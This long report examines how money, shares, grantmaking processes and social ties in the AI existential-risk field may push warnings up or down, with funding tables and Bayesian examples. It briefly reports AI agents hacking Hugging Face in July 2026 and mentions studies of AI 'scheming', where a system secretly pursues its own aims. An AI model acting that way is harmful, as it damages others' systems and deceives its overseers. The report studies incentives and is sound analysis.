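# Financial and social incentives in the AI existential-risk community: how funding, employment and reputation shape who speaks about catastrophic risk

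## Who warns about AI catastrophe, who pays them, and how incentives can bias what is said

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, grantmakers and company staff who work to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or is permanently ruined. Many of the people who warn about these outcomes earn their living from the subject, and a fairly small number of foundations, companies and universities fund them. Some critics suspect that this money rewards people for raising alarm, while others suspect that it rewards them for offering reassurance, because a growing share comes from the companies that build AI systems.

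"AI safety" also has a wider sense that includes everyday harms such as accidents and misuse. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) traces the narrow definition, which centres on catastrophe, to the first uses of the phrase and argues against a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. The debate over incentives is mostly about the narrow sense.

### The people and their paymasters

Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models, employ many of the field's best-known researchers. These researchers are often paid partly in equity (shares, or rights to shares), so their wealth can rise and fall with the company's value. The companies also control access to their models and review what their staff publish.

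Nonprofit researchers and advocates depend on gifts. FAR.AI, which does technical research, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that its principal supporters included three of the field's regular funders: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Nonprofits differ in what they will accept. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress, takes company money, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

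Academics draw a university salary and look more independent, but their research groups often get money from the same sources. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a 2023 survey of the field's finances, concluded that most of the academic safety groups it listed probably relied on funders from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. EA supplied much of the field's early money and staff.

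Many of these people receive funding through a grantmaker, a person or organization that decides which projects get a donor's money. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

These groups overlap a good deal. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, from the AI publication Transformer, reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies and that METR has hired former Coefficient staff. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder.

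Ties like these create conflicts of interest, which are personal stakes that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not they do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda written under the think tank RAND's disclosure rules, is unusually frank about one. Its recommendations include standards for auditing AI companies and testing their security. It discloses that these recommendations match services that the security firm Irregular sells, that they could enlarge Irregular's market, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the study. This gives readers a reason to examine the recommendations more closely, but it doesn't settle whether AI companies need security audits.

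### From a few donors to AI fortunes

The field began with very little money. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, start its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI first aimed to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, then turned to its dangers in 2005. A small circle of private donors, led by the investor Peter Thiel, funded it. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became its first investor, so he was already funding both warnings about advanced AI and attempts to build it. In 2014 MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work in the field with a combined $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 and helped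 finance the founding of OpenAI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some safety programme, and together they spent perhaps $6.6 million.

Open Philanthropy started its AI risk programme around the same time and soon became the largest funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Other money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and from cryptocurrency. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists a series of gifts to MIRI from people who got rich in the 2017 price boom, and in 2021 one anonymous crypto donor gave it $15.6 million. The crypto exchange FTX financed a large new fund in 2022 and went bankrupt the same year. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI. Critics inside the community say the grant helped OpenAI speed up the technology they feared. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some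 say over safety there.

AI has since become the source of the largest fortunes the field could draw on. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has begun to plan safety grants. In January 2026, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth, as Fortune (2026) reported. At the price of the company's stock market listing in November, that was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can revoke them, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out, and they cover every sort of charity. Much of the change in funding is therefore still to come. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), all the big funders except the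 OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time, and donors new to the cause had brought in little. But expected money can also influence people. A nonprofit that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff next year has a reason to be careful what it says about Anthropic now.

### Four ways an incentive can act

Money and reputation can affect public warnings about AI catastrophe by changing who works in the field, what they believe, which of their beliefs they voice, and how many of them claim beliefs they don't hold. Each effect can strengthen or weaken the warnings.

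| Effect | Inflates warnings when | Softens warnings when | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | worried people seek safety jobs, and funders choose those who agree with them | worried people refuse company jobs or resign | groups differ, but individuals held the same views before they joined |
| Motivated reasoning | a grant or a reputation rests on the danger | a salary or equity rests on the product | a person's views move after the stake changes, without new evidence |
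| Self-censorship | doubters keep quiet among worried colleagues | worried employees or grantees keep quiet | anonymous answers differ from signed ones; people talk differently after they leave |
| Grift | donors pay for alarm | donors or companies pay for reassurance | private messages and spending contradict the professed aim |

A selection effect is a pattern caused by who enters or leaves a group, without anyone changing their mind. It can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 machine-learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 2%. If 50 of the first group and nine of the second go to work on AI safety, the average estimate among those 59 is about 26%, compared with about 5% across the profession. A survey of safety researchers would show this higher average even though no one had been paid to change their view.

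Funders and employers select topics as well as people. In the events that *A genealogy of AI safety* charts, work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60% and Anthropic became the best-connected organisation. Employers who prefer research that fits their products would produce such a shift, but so would researchers' access to powerful models to experiment on, which they did not have in 2010.

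Motivated reasoning means sincerely reaching the conclusion that suits one's interests. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who see it in studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own. Most of those studies, they argue, come from a small and tight-knit set of authors whose concern about AI may lead them to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Critics also suspect motivated reasoning in arguments for less drastic action. Karnofsky, writing as an Anthropic employee, has argued for safety measures that companies can adopt without slowing down, and critics call this a convenient belief for someone in that position. That may be so, but Campos and Schiff place Karnofsky among the less pessimistic thinkers in the field as early as 2015, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic may attract people who already think this way, which would explain the case about as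 well. Separating the two explanations requires comparing the same person's views before and after a change of stake, and even then a new job brings new information along with the new salary.

Self-censorship is withholding or softening a view for fear of the consequences of saying it. Inside companies, it mostly softens warnings. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about a large review process involving policy, communications and legal staff, whose comments were mostly about how a paper would look. Researchers who expected a refusal avoided the project, so some of the lost research left no record. In another account, a former OpenAI researcher said the company set a far lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Some departing staff also face a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids them to criticise the company.

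Social pressure can also silence doubters. In Berkeley and San Francisco, a safety researcher's friends, housemates and grantmakers may all belong to one circle, and a researcher who decided the danger was small would risk friendships as well as funding by saying so. Academics long faced the opposite pressure. Until quite recently, most of their colleagues thought the subject "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, and a young computer scientist could lose some respect by talking about extinction.

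Grift means professing a cause's aims to get its money or status, without trying to serve those aims. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm holds stakes in AI companies, made a well-known version of this charge. He sorted the people who warn about AI into "Baptists", who are sincere, and "Bootleggers", who expect to make money from the resulting regulation (SiliconANGLE, 2023). The second label is broader than grift because it can include an executive who fully believes a warning and also profits from rules that keep out competitors.

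Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for a related practice, in which company leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present their own firm as the responsible builder that must get there first. If that description is fair, the same speech exaggerates the danger and weakens the case for restraining the speaker. Only evidence of conduct, such as a safety budget spent on something else, could show that the speaker is pretending.

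### How much a paid speaker's word is worth

A person who gains from making a claim may still be right, as when a roofer who would be paid for the repair says that a roof leaks. The speaker's pay matters mainly when listeners can't check the argument or experiment behind a claim and have to rely on the speaker's word. Much of the public debate about AI risk is like this, because few people can examine an unreleased model or judge a forecast of something that has never happened.

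Probability theory gives a way to measure the loss. What counts is how much more often the speaker would make the statement if it were true than if it were false:

likelihood ratio = P(says it | true) / P(says it | false)

A listener can update on a warning by multiplying the prior odds of danger by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would warn if the danger were real divided by the probability that they would warn if it were not. In an invented example, a disinterested expert would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.3 if it were not, so the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. An expert whom a donor pays to warn would do so with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, so the ratio is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.2. A listener who began at 20% (odds of 1 to 4) moves to 43% after hearing the disinterested expert but only 23% after hearing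 the paid one. The paid expert is more likely to warn when the danger is real, but their warning is weaker evidence because they would probably have warned even if there were no danger.

The rule gives more weight to people who speak against their interest. Suppose an employee with valuable equity would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The ratio is 15, so a warning raises the same listener's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to 79%. Silence from people whom a company pays is weak evidence of safety. In this example, it has a ratio of 0.7/0.98, or about 0.71, and lowers the listener's estimate only from 20% to 15%.

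It is often unclear which way an interest points. When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, admirers see an admission that invites regulation, and think a company would be very unlikely to make it without real cause. On Andreessen's reading, such a statement is good business, so a company would be likely to make it even without real cause, and the ratio is close to 1. In addition, ratios can be multiplied together only when the speakers are independent. Ten researchers who share a funder, a reading list and a set of friends do not supply ten separate ratios of 3, and neither do ten executives when the value of their shares depends on the same boom.

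### What the different kinds of evidence can establish

Grant records list names, dates and sums, so they show who depends on whom. They do not show what a grantee would have said under a different funder, and they are incomplete. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that Coefficient's public database omits a $160 million grant. Pay and equity figures show the size of a person's financial stake, but share prices change quickly, and someone with a large stake may still hold an honest opinion.

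US election filings record political spending, especially when it goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Filings and media grants indicate which messages donors want the public to hear. The amounts cannot show whether any speaker changed position to suit the donors.

Case reports, such as a leaked contract or a resignation letter, can prove that a particular pressure existed, sometimes beyond dispute. They are poor evidence of how common that pressure is, because the cases of people who quietly gave in go unreported. Interviews and fieldwork can reveal more about people's motives and what they leave unsaid, but the samples are small and often include anonymous people who have quarrelled with an employer or a funder.

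Surveys can compare the beliefs of company staff, nonprofit researchers and outsiders, but unless they follow the same people over time, any difference may reflect only who joined each group. Forecasts can also be checked against events. If researchers with equity were regularly wrong in the direction that favored their shares, that would be a sign of bias. This check works only for questions whose outcomes become known, and there are no earlier cases of extinction to learn from, a problem Campos and Schiff observe for the field as a whole.

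According to theories of grift, people who feign concern about AI risk should become more common under certain conditions, such as when funding arrives faster than grantmakers can check how it is used. These predictions can only be partly tested, because someone who feigns concern well looks much like a believer to outsiders.

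## Grant records: how much money there is and who controls it

Thirteen philanthropic funders gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals are sums of the figures in the November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Manifund, which runs an online grants platform, compiles the bulletin and is one of the smaller funders listed. For comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and about $40 million from EA donors in 2019.

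| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | a target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | its own target |
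| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 64 | published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | private communication with Manifund |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | payments up to November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | 10 | a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
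| Manifund | 6 | 8 | payments up to November, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1 | 4 | money left by its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

### Checking the largest figures

Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the total of two public lists of grants, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, however, the head of that work reported $351 million of commitments in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations), up from $168 million in 2024. It is unclear whether this includes grants for AI policy. Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement, says the governance and policy team directed over $140 million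 in 2025. If the $351 million excludes that money, Coefficient gave about $490 million for AI that year.

Coefficient Giving's job advertisement originally gave the $1 billion as the expected 2026 total for AI and biosecurity together, and Manifund still describes it as an allocation to catastrophic risks. By September, however, Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion to AI work alone and had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity separately. It committed $352 million to the AI portfolio in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

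Part of the $1.85 billion committed in 2026 will be spent in 2027 and later, because some grants cover several years. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

Manifund's estimate of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is the least certain of the large figures. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that the foundation owned 26% of OpenAI, worth around $130 billion, when it promised in March to invest at least $1 billion during the year across all its programmes. It had paid out only about $7.6 million in 2024. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", and Manifund assumed that more would follow. By 1 November the foundation had not published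 a list of recipients. Some of the money will go to problems other than catastrophic risk from AI, because "AI resilience" also covers natural disease outbreaks and AI's effects on young people. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the programme.

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. Macroscopic also gives to animal welfare and to work on democracy, so its $100 million overstates its AI giving. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. It gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Some of that may have been in 2025, so the blank in the table may make the field's growth look a little faster than it was.

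Some money appears twice in these records. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund's platform, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone's first round. These overlaps are small compared with the total of $1.85 billion.

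The omissions are probably larger. The table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7 million of grants for 2025, and small programmes such as Founders Pledge's, which directed just over $1 million in six months, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. It also leaves out government and company money, including what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, and OpenAI contributed $7.5 million to it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI says its money does not affect which projects the fund selects.

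### How funders choose

An applicant to Coefficient usually has to convince one member of staff. This grantmaker may renew an earlier grant or respond to a proposal, but increasingly starts the project. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, explains the process in a recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026). Staff look for something the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies, then recruit a founder to build it and help the new organisation get started. The grantmaker investigates whether to fund the project and how much to give, and a typical grant then needs active approval from just one other person. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation.

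This gives a few dozen people a great deal of influence. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient grant staff on AI-focused teams, or about $23 million per person in 2026. Muehlhauser told potential applicants in a post that a new hire would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year and might direct more than $100 million. Some of these hires come straight from university. One commenter objected that the four early-career hires Muehlhauser named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

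Staff also change the proposals they receive. Muehlhauser mentions "creative steering and reshaping by the investigator". This can improve a project, since an experienced grantmaker may know what others have already tried, but it also means that a funded plan may be partly the funder's. In his letter, Berger warns against funders who treat grantees almost like subcontractors.

SFF has more people judge applications. Jaan Tallinn was its only main funder until Dustin Moskovitz joined the 2026 round, in which twelve part-time recommenders assessed applications. Each recommender estimates how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, which normally falls as the grant grows. The funders say how much they want to defer to each recommender. An algorithm then takes the recommenders in turn, allocating money in small amounts to the applicant where each thinks the next dollar would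 do the most good, given what the others have already allocated.

SFF's algorithm favours projects with at least one strong supporter. Suppose one of six recommenders thinks a protest group is the best possible use of $300,000 and the other five would give it nothing. A committee that averaged the scores would probably turn the group down, but the algorithm can fund it from the one supporter's share. This should make it safer for applicants to hold unpopular views, if at least one recommender shares them.

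But applicants must first get into the round. SFF guarantees a place to anyone who has received a "Speculation Grant", a quick award that about 40 selected people can make from budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each. Over 95% of the applications SFF evaluated in past rounds had received one, so they had already persuaded one of these insiders before the recommenders started work.

SFF's recommenders are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender three times, describes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* struggling to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more good applications than the round could support, and it was impossible to investigate them all seriously, so Mowshowitz writes that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." A hurried evaluator is likely to rely on what colleagues already think of an applicant, so a good reputation within the community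 probably helps applicants get funded.

In the 2026 round, the company that administers SFF also declined to process some applications that its evaluators had recommended. It asked a panel of nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It has named four of the nine, including FAR.AI, which receives SFF money and so had a possible conflict of interest when it commented on other applicants. The company said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen public AI discourse". This is an explicit condition on grantees' tone, but it leaves them free to say how large they think the danger is.

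Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, uses a similar process with fifteen evaluators. It charges donors a fee of up to 5% on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators. On a $45 million round, the evaluators would receive at most $900,000, or $60,000 each if they shared it equally. Because their pay rises with the total granted, they have a reason to want larger rounds, but no obvious reason to prefer alarming applicants over reassuring ones.

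In regranting, a platform such as Manifund gives an individual a budget to fund projects without asking a committee. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* recommends the method for its speed and cites the research group Timaeus as proof that it works. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, the alignment organisation that received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million. Manifund chose this example while raising money for the programme, so it is weak evidence of how regrants usually turn out. It does show that a few individuals can, through early grants, decide who is around to receive the big grants later.

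The smallest grants are BlueDot's "rapid grants", which take about 15 minutes to apply for. BlueDot has made 1,181 of them, totaling $3.5 million, or about $3,000 each. It has also made 95 career transition grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. A grant of that size can replace a salary for some months, so it can determine whether someone enters the field. The single grant to Resolution was 17 times as large as all of BlueDot's grants combined, which total about $9 million.

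Funders can also choose a subject and invite proposals on it. In Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis and Macroscopic offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China could make AI safer. Applicants could disagree about what those countries should do, but someone who thought the subject unimportant had no reason to apply.

### How concentrated the money is

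Coefficient's share of Manifund's total fell between the two years, even though its own giving more than doubled:

2025: 409 / 566 = 72%

2026: 1,000 / 1,852 = 54%

Economists often summarise concentration by squaring each funder's share of the money, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. The result is the number of equally large funders that would give the same concentration. For the funders in the table, it rises from about 1.8 in 2025 to about 3.0 in 2026. So even with 13 funders listed, the choice of funders is still comparable to having three of equal size.

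The uncertainties above do not change Coefficient's share much. Its 2025 share is 67% if only its AI fund counts, and 76% if the policy grants are added to the $351 million. For 2026, most of the fall in its share depends on money that other funders have promised or that Manifund has estimated. If the OpenAI Foundation gave $130 million instead of $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 58%.

The trend looks different when the money is counted by donor. Muehlhauser expected Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to give about $1 billion for AI in 2026, with more from other donors whom Coefficient advises. Moskovitz also put $29 million into SFF's 2026 round, nearly as much as Tallinn's $34 million, and pledged about $5 million to Lightcone's first round. Together with the Good Ventures money, that makes about $1,034 million, or 56% of the total. The SFF and Lightcone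 money hardly changes the percentage, but it matters to grantees because SFF used to be a place to look for money that did not come from Moskovitz, and in 2026 he paid for 46% of its main round.

The couple's share in 2025 is less certain. According to Berger's letter, other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes that year. If that outside money was spread evenly across causes, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied about $327 million of the $409 million for AI, or 58% of the field's total, and their share barely fell between 2025 and 2026. If all the outside money went to AI, which is unlikely, their share was only about 37% in 2025 and has since risen. The drop from 72% to 54% shows that more organisations now hand out money, but it is weaker evidence that the field depends less on its largest donors.

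Those donors can keep giving for a long time. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion in late 2025, with about another $10 billion in the couple's foundation. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion across all causes in 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Even if the couple paid for all of that and their assets stopped growing, the money would last about ten years. Donations from AI company shareholders could still make the existing donors a smaller part of the field. But the new donors may not be fully independent of the old ones. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends heavily on the AI boom.

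A grantee can have many funders and still depend on one. FAR.AI said that diverse funding helped it stay independent, and named five principal supporters behind its $30 million, including a fund backed by an association of AI companies. But Chen (2025), in notes for a talk, listed a $25 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI over two to three years. If that grant is part of the $30 million, Coefficient, one of the five, supplied most of the money.

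David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in 2025 that wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion of spending on existential risk to a small group that included Moskovitz, Tallinn and the founder of FTX. Weiss-Blatt is right that a few donors provide most of the money. To support his conclusion, Sacks would also need evidence that the grants changed public opinion, and people may distrust AI for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as worry about their jobs.

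### Beside the AI industry and the workforce

Spending on AI itself is far larger. In 2025 Chen put the ratio of AI spending to safety spending at between 100 to 1 and 1,000 to 1. The ratio for 2026 depends on what counts as AI development. *The AI Race* (2026), a personal web page of statistics, gives global AI spending as $2.52 trillion, about 1,400 times the philanthropic total for 2026. That figure presumably includes what customers pay for AI products, so it probably overstates spending on development. In late 2025 Tuna said "hundreds of billions of dollars" were going into making AI more capable. Spending of $200 billion would be 108 times the philanthropic total, and $900 billion would be nearly 500 times.

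These ratios leave out safety work that companies fund themselves, so they exaggerate the gap somewhat. They are also a poor measure of the pressure on any one person. A nonprofit researcher whose whole salary comes from Coefficient has more reason to worry about Coefficient's opinion than about the size of the chip market. The industry's advantage matters more to someone choosing between a nonprofit and a company, or to a donor deciding whether an advertising campaign could compete with the industry's.

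The field is small enough for large grants to make a visible difference. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy, up from 400 in total in 2022. The true number for 2025 is probably higher, because the count is based on a list of organisations and readers quickly pointed out some that were missing. The estimates for earlier years are less reliable. In a reply to a reader, the author conceded that the model treats each organisation as having had its current number of staff since it was founded, which makes the figures for early years too high.

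Dividing $566 million by 1,100 people gives about $515,000 per person in 2025. This is not average pay, because grants also fund computing time, events and trainees, and AI companies employ some of the 1,100. If the workforce kept growing at its 2022–2025 rate of about 40% a year, it would reach roughly 1,540 in 2026, and the money expected per person would be about $1.2 million. Philanthropic money has therefore probably grown much faster than the number of people available to use it.

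That should strengthen the position of researchers whom several funders want to hire or support, because someone with other offers is freer to disagree with a funder. It helps people unknown to grantmakers less, because Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time rather than money.

### What grant records cannot show

Coefficient's public database omits the $160 million for Resolution, the grant of more than $70 million to Redwood and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. By November its two relevant lists showed $287 million for 2026, well under a third of what Coefficient expects to commit. Manifund's grant database, Trace, covers more funders. It held $2.8 billion of grants when *Announcing Trace* introduced it in August, and $3.5 billion by November. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause labels and that totals are best guesses where funders do not report. Trace's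 estimate for the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2026 is $25 million, while Manifund's bulletin gives $40 million.

Most funders do not publish the names of applicants they reject, which is a more serious gap for a study of incentives. To find out whether a funder penalizes applicants for their views, a researcher would need to compare applicants of similar quality who hold different views, including those who were rejected. Manifund is a partial exception because applicants post their proposals publicly and anyone can see which ones received no money.

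Even a full list of rejections would be hard to interpret. Commenting on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million. He asked why Coefficient needed so many more grantmakers if SFF's temporary evaluators could see this in a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might have unfilled needs because it wanted money from other sources, because its next project fell below Coefficient's standard, because its needs had changed since the last grant, or because nobody had had time to look. None of these reasons involves disapproval of what the organisation says, but a funder that did disapprove could give the same reasons, and an outsider with only the grant records could not tell the difference.

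Some projects never reach a funder. The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for AI safety money, and Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and does not respond to most proposals. Where applications are open, a researcher may still drop an idea after guessing that funders will dislike it, and no database records that decision. Someone might reasonably make that guess if they want to argue that catastrophic risk is small or that the field's largest donor is doing harm, or if they want to organise protests that funders would consider too inflammatory.

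The effect on what grantees publish is equally hard to see. When AI agents hacked the software site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. Berger told Smith that such infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropy, which is plausible given the size of the grant. An outsider would need drafts, correspondence or testimony to learn whether the money affected the analysis. Evidence of influence can also disappear from the records. SFF removed one researcher from its 2026 list after objecting to his public statements, and the revised list does not show that SFF had recommended him.

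## Pay, shares and pledges: what individuals and donors stand to gain or lose

Someone deciding whether to speak out is likely to think about their own salary, shares and next job. The best-paying nonprofits now offer senior safety researchers almost as much salary as a frontier AI company does. Most of the difference in total pay comes from the company's shares, which could end up worth nothing or many times their original value.

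### One researcher, three kinds of employer

The example below assumes that a senior researcher works on catastrophic risk and stays in one job for four years. OpenAI has offered $310,000 to $460,000 a year for research on "preparedness", its term for work on catastrophic risks from its models. By one estimate, the job also comes with shares worth about $500,000, which the example treats as a yearly figure. METR has offered up to $450,000 for senior research staff. Manifund lists engineering jobs at Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that administers SFF, at $250,000 to $350,000. University pay varies a lot by country and rank, so the example assumes $150,000, a plausible salary for an American computer science professor.

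| Employer | Yearly salary | Salary over four years | Shares over four years, at their value when granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, preparedness research | $310,000–460,000 | $1.24–1.84 million | about $2 million |
| METR, senior research | up to $450,000 | up to $1.8 million | none |
| Survival and Flourishing Corp, engineering | $250,000–350,000 | $1.0–1.4 million | none |
| University (assumed) | $150,000 | $0.6 million | none |

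At the top of both ranges, OpenAI pays only $40,000 more in salary over four years than METR does. Shares bring the OpenAI total to $3.84 million if the share price doesn't change, and to $5.84 million, more than three times what METR pays, if the price doubles. If the company fails, only the $1.84 million in salary remains. The university researcher earns about a third as much as the METR researcher, though a tenured professor has a job that no funder or company can easily take away.

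Anthropic's staff have recently seen a far larger rise. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. The shares closed at $88.30 on 20 November 2026, two days after the company set the price for its stock market listing, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A researcher granted $2 million of shares at the March 2025 price would have received about 356,500, worth $31.5 million at the November close. Companies usually release such shares gradually. If the company released these in equal monthly portions over four years, the researcher would have owned $13.1 million worth by November and would have lost the other $18.4 million by leaving then.

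Shares probably affect what people say mainly through the money they would lose by leaving. One researcher's blog post is unlikely to move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, so a warning costs its author little as a shareholder. But being fired or resigning can cost them millions. Some companies have also tried to use shares to enforce silence.

The typical stake at Anthropic may be larger than the example assumes. Its board approved new share grants worth $5.8 billion after June 2026, according to Protos. That averages $1.1 million for each of the company's about 5,300 employees, although the board surely didn't divide it evenly and the grants probably cover several years of work.

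Employees who have already sold some shares have less to lose by speaking out. In 2025, Anthropic let staff who had been there at least two years sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It held a second sale in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, and the sellers included Dario and Daniela Amodei and Holden Karnofsky. Anyone who sold $2 million of shares in 2025 missed most of the later rise, but had enough money to leave without financial hardship. A long-serving employee may therefore be richer and freer to speak than a recent recruit whose wealth is all in shares that the company has yet to release.

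### Whose livelihood depends on which belief

A critic wrote on a discussion forum for effective altruists that MIRI pays Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. The critic argued that if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low, donations would stop and both would lose their jobs. The critic added that their experience has little use elsewhere, so their livelihoods depend more on belief in the danger than those of most people in the field. Yudkowsky replied in the discussion and did not dispute his stated salary.

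The critic was replying to a reader who had accused the founders of Mechanize, a start-up, of motivated reasoning. The founders openly want to speed up AI, and the reader was responding to a long attack they had co-written on Yudkowsky and Soares's case for extinction risk. Others then pointed out that one of the founders would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded, and so stood to gain far more than $600,000. A former MIRI intern remarked that even interns there had earned close to Soares's rate.

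Comparing salaries doesn't settle this, because what matters is how much a person would lose by changing their mind:

financial stake = income while holding the view − income after giving it up

Soares was a software engineer at Microsoft and Google and could probably earn more in industry, so his financial stake in the danger may be zero or negative. Yudkowsky's stake depends on what a well-known writer without a conventional career could earn elsewhere. If he could find another job paying $600,000, as the Mechanize founder believed, he has no financial stake. If he could earn only $150,000, his stake is $450,000 a year. A start-up founder's stake is much larger, even when success is unlikely. For example, a hypothetical 5% chance of making $1 billion has an expected value of $50 million, which equals about 111 years of Yudkowsky's possible $450,000 annual loss.

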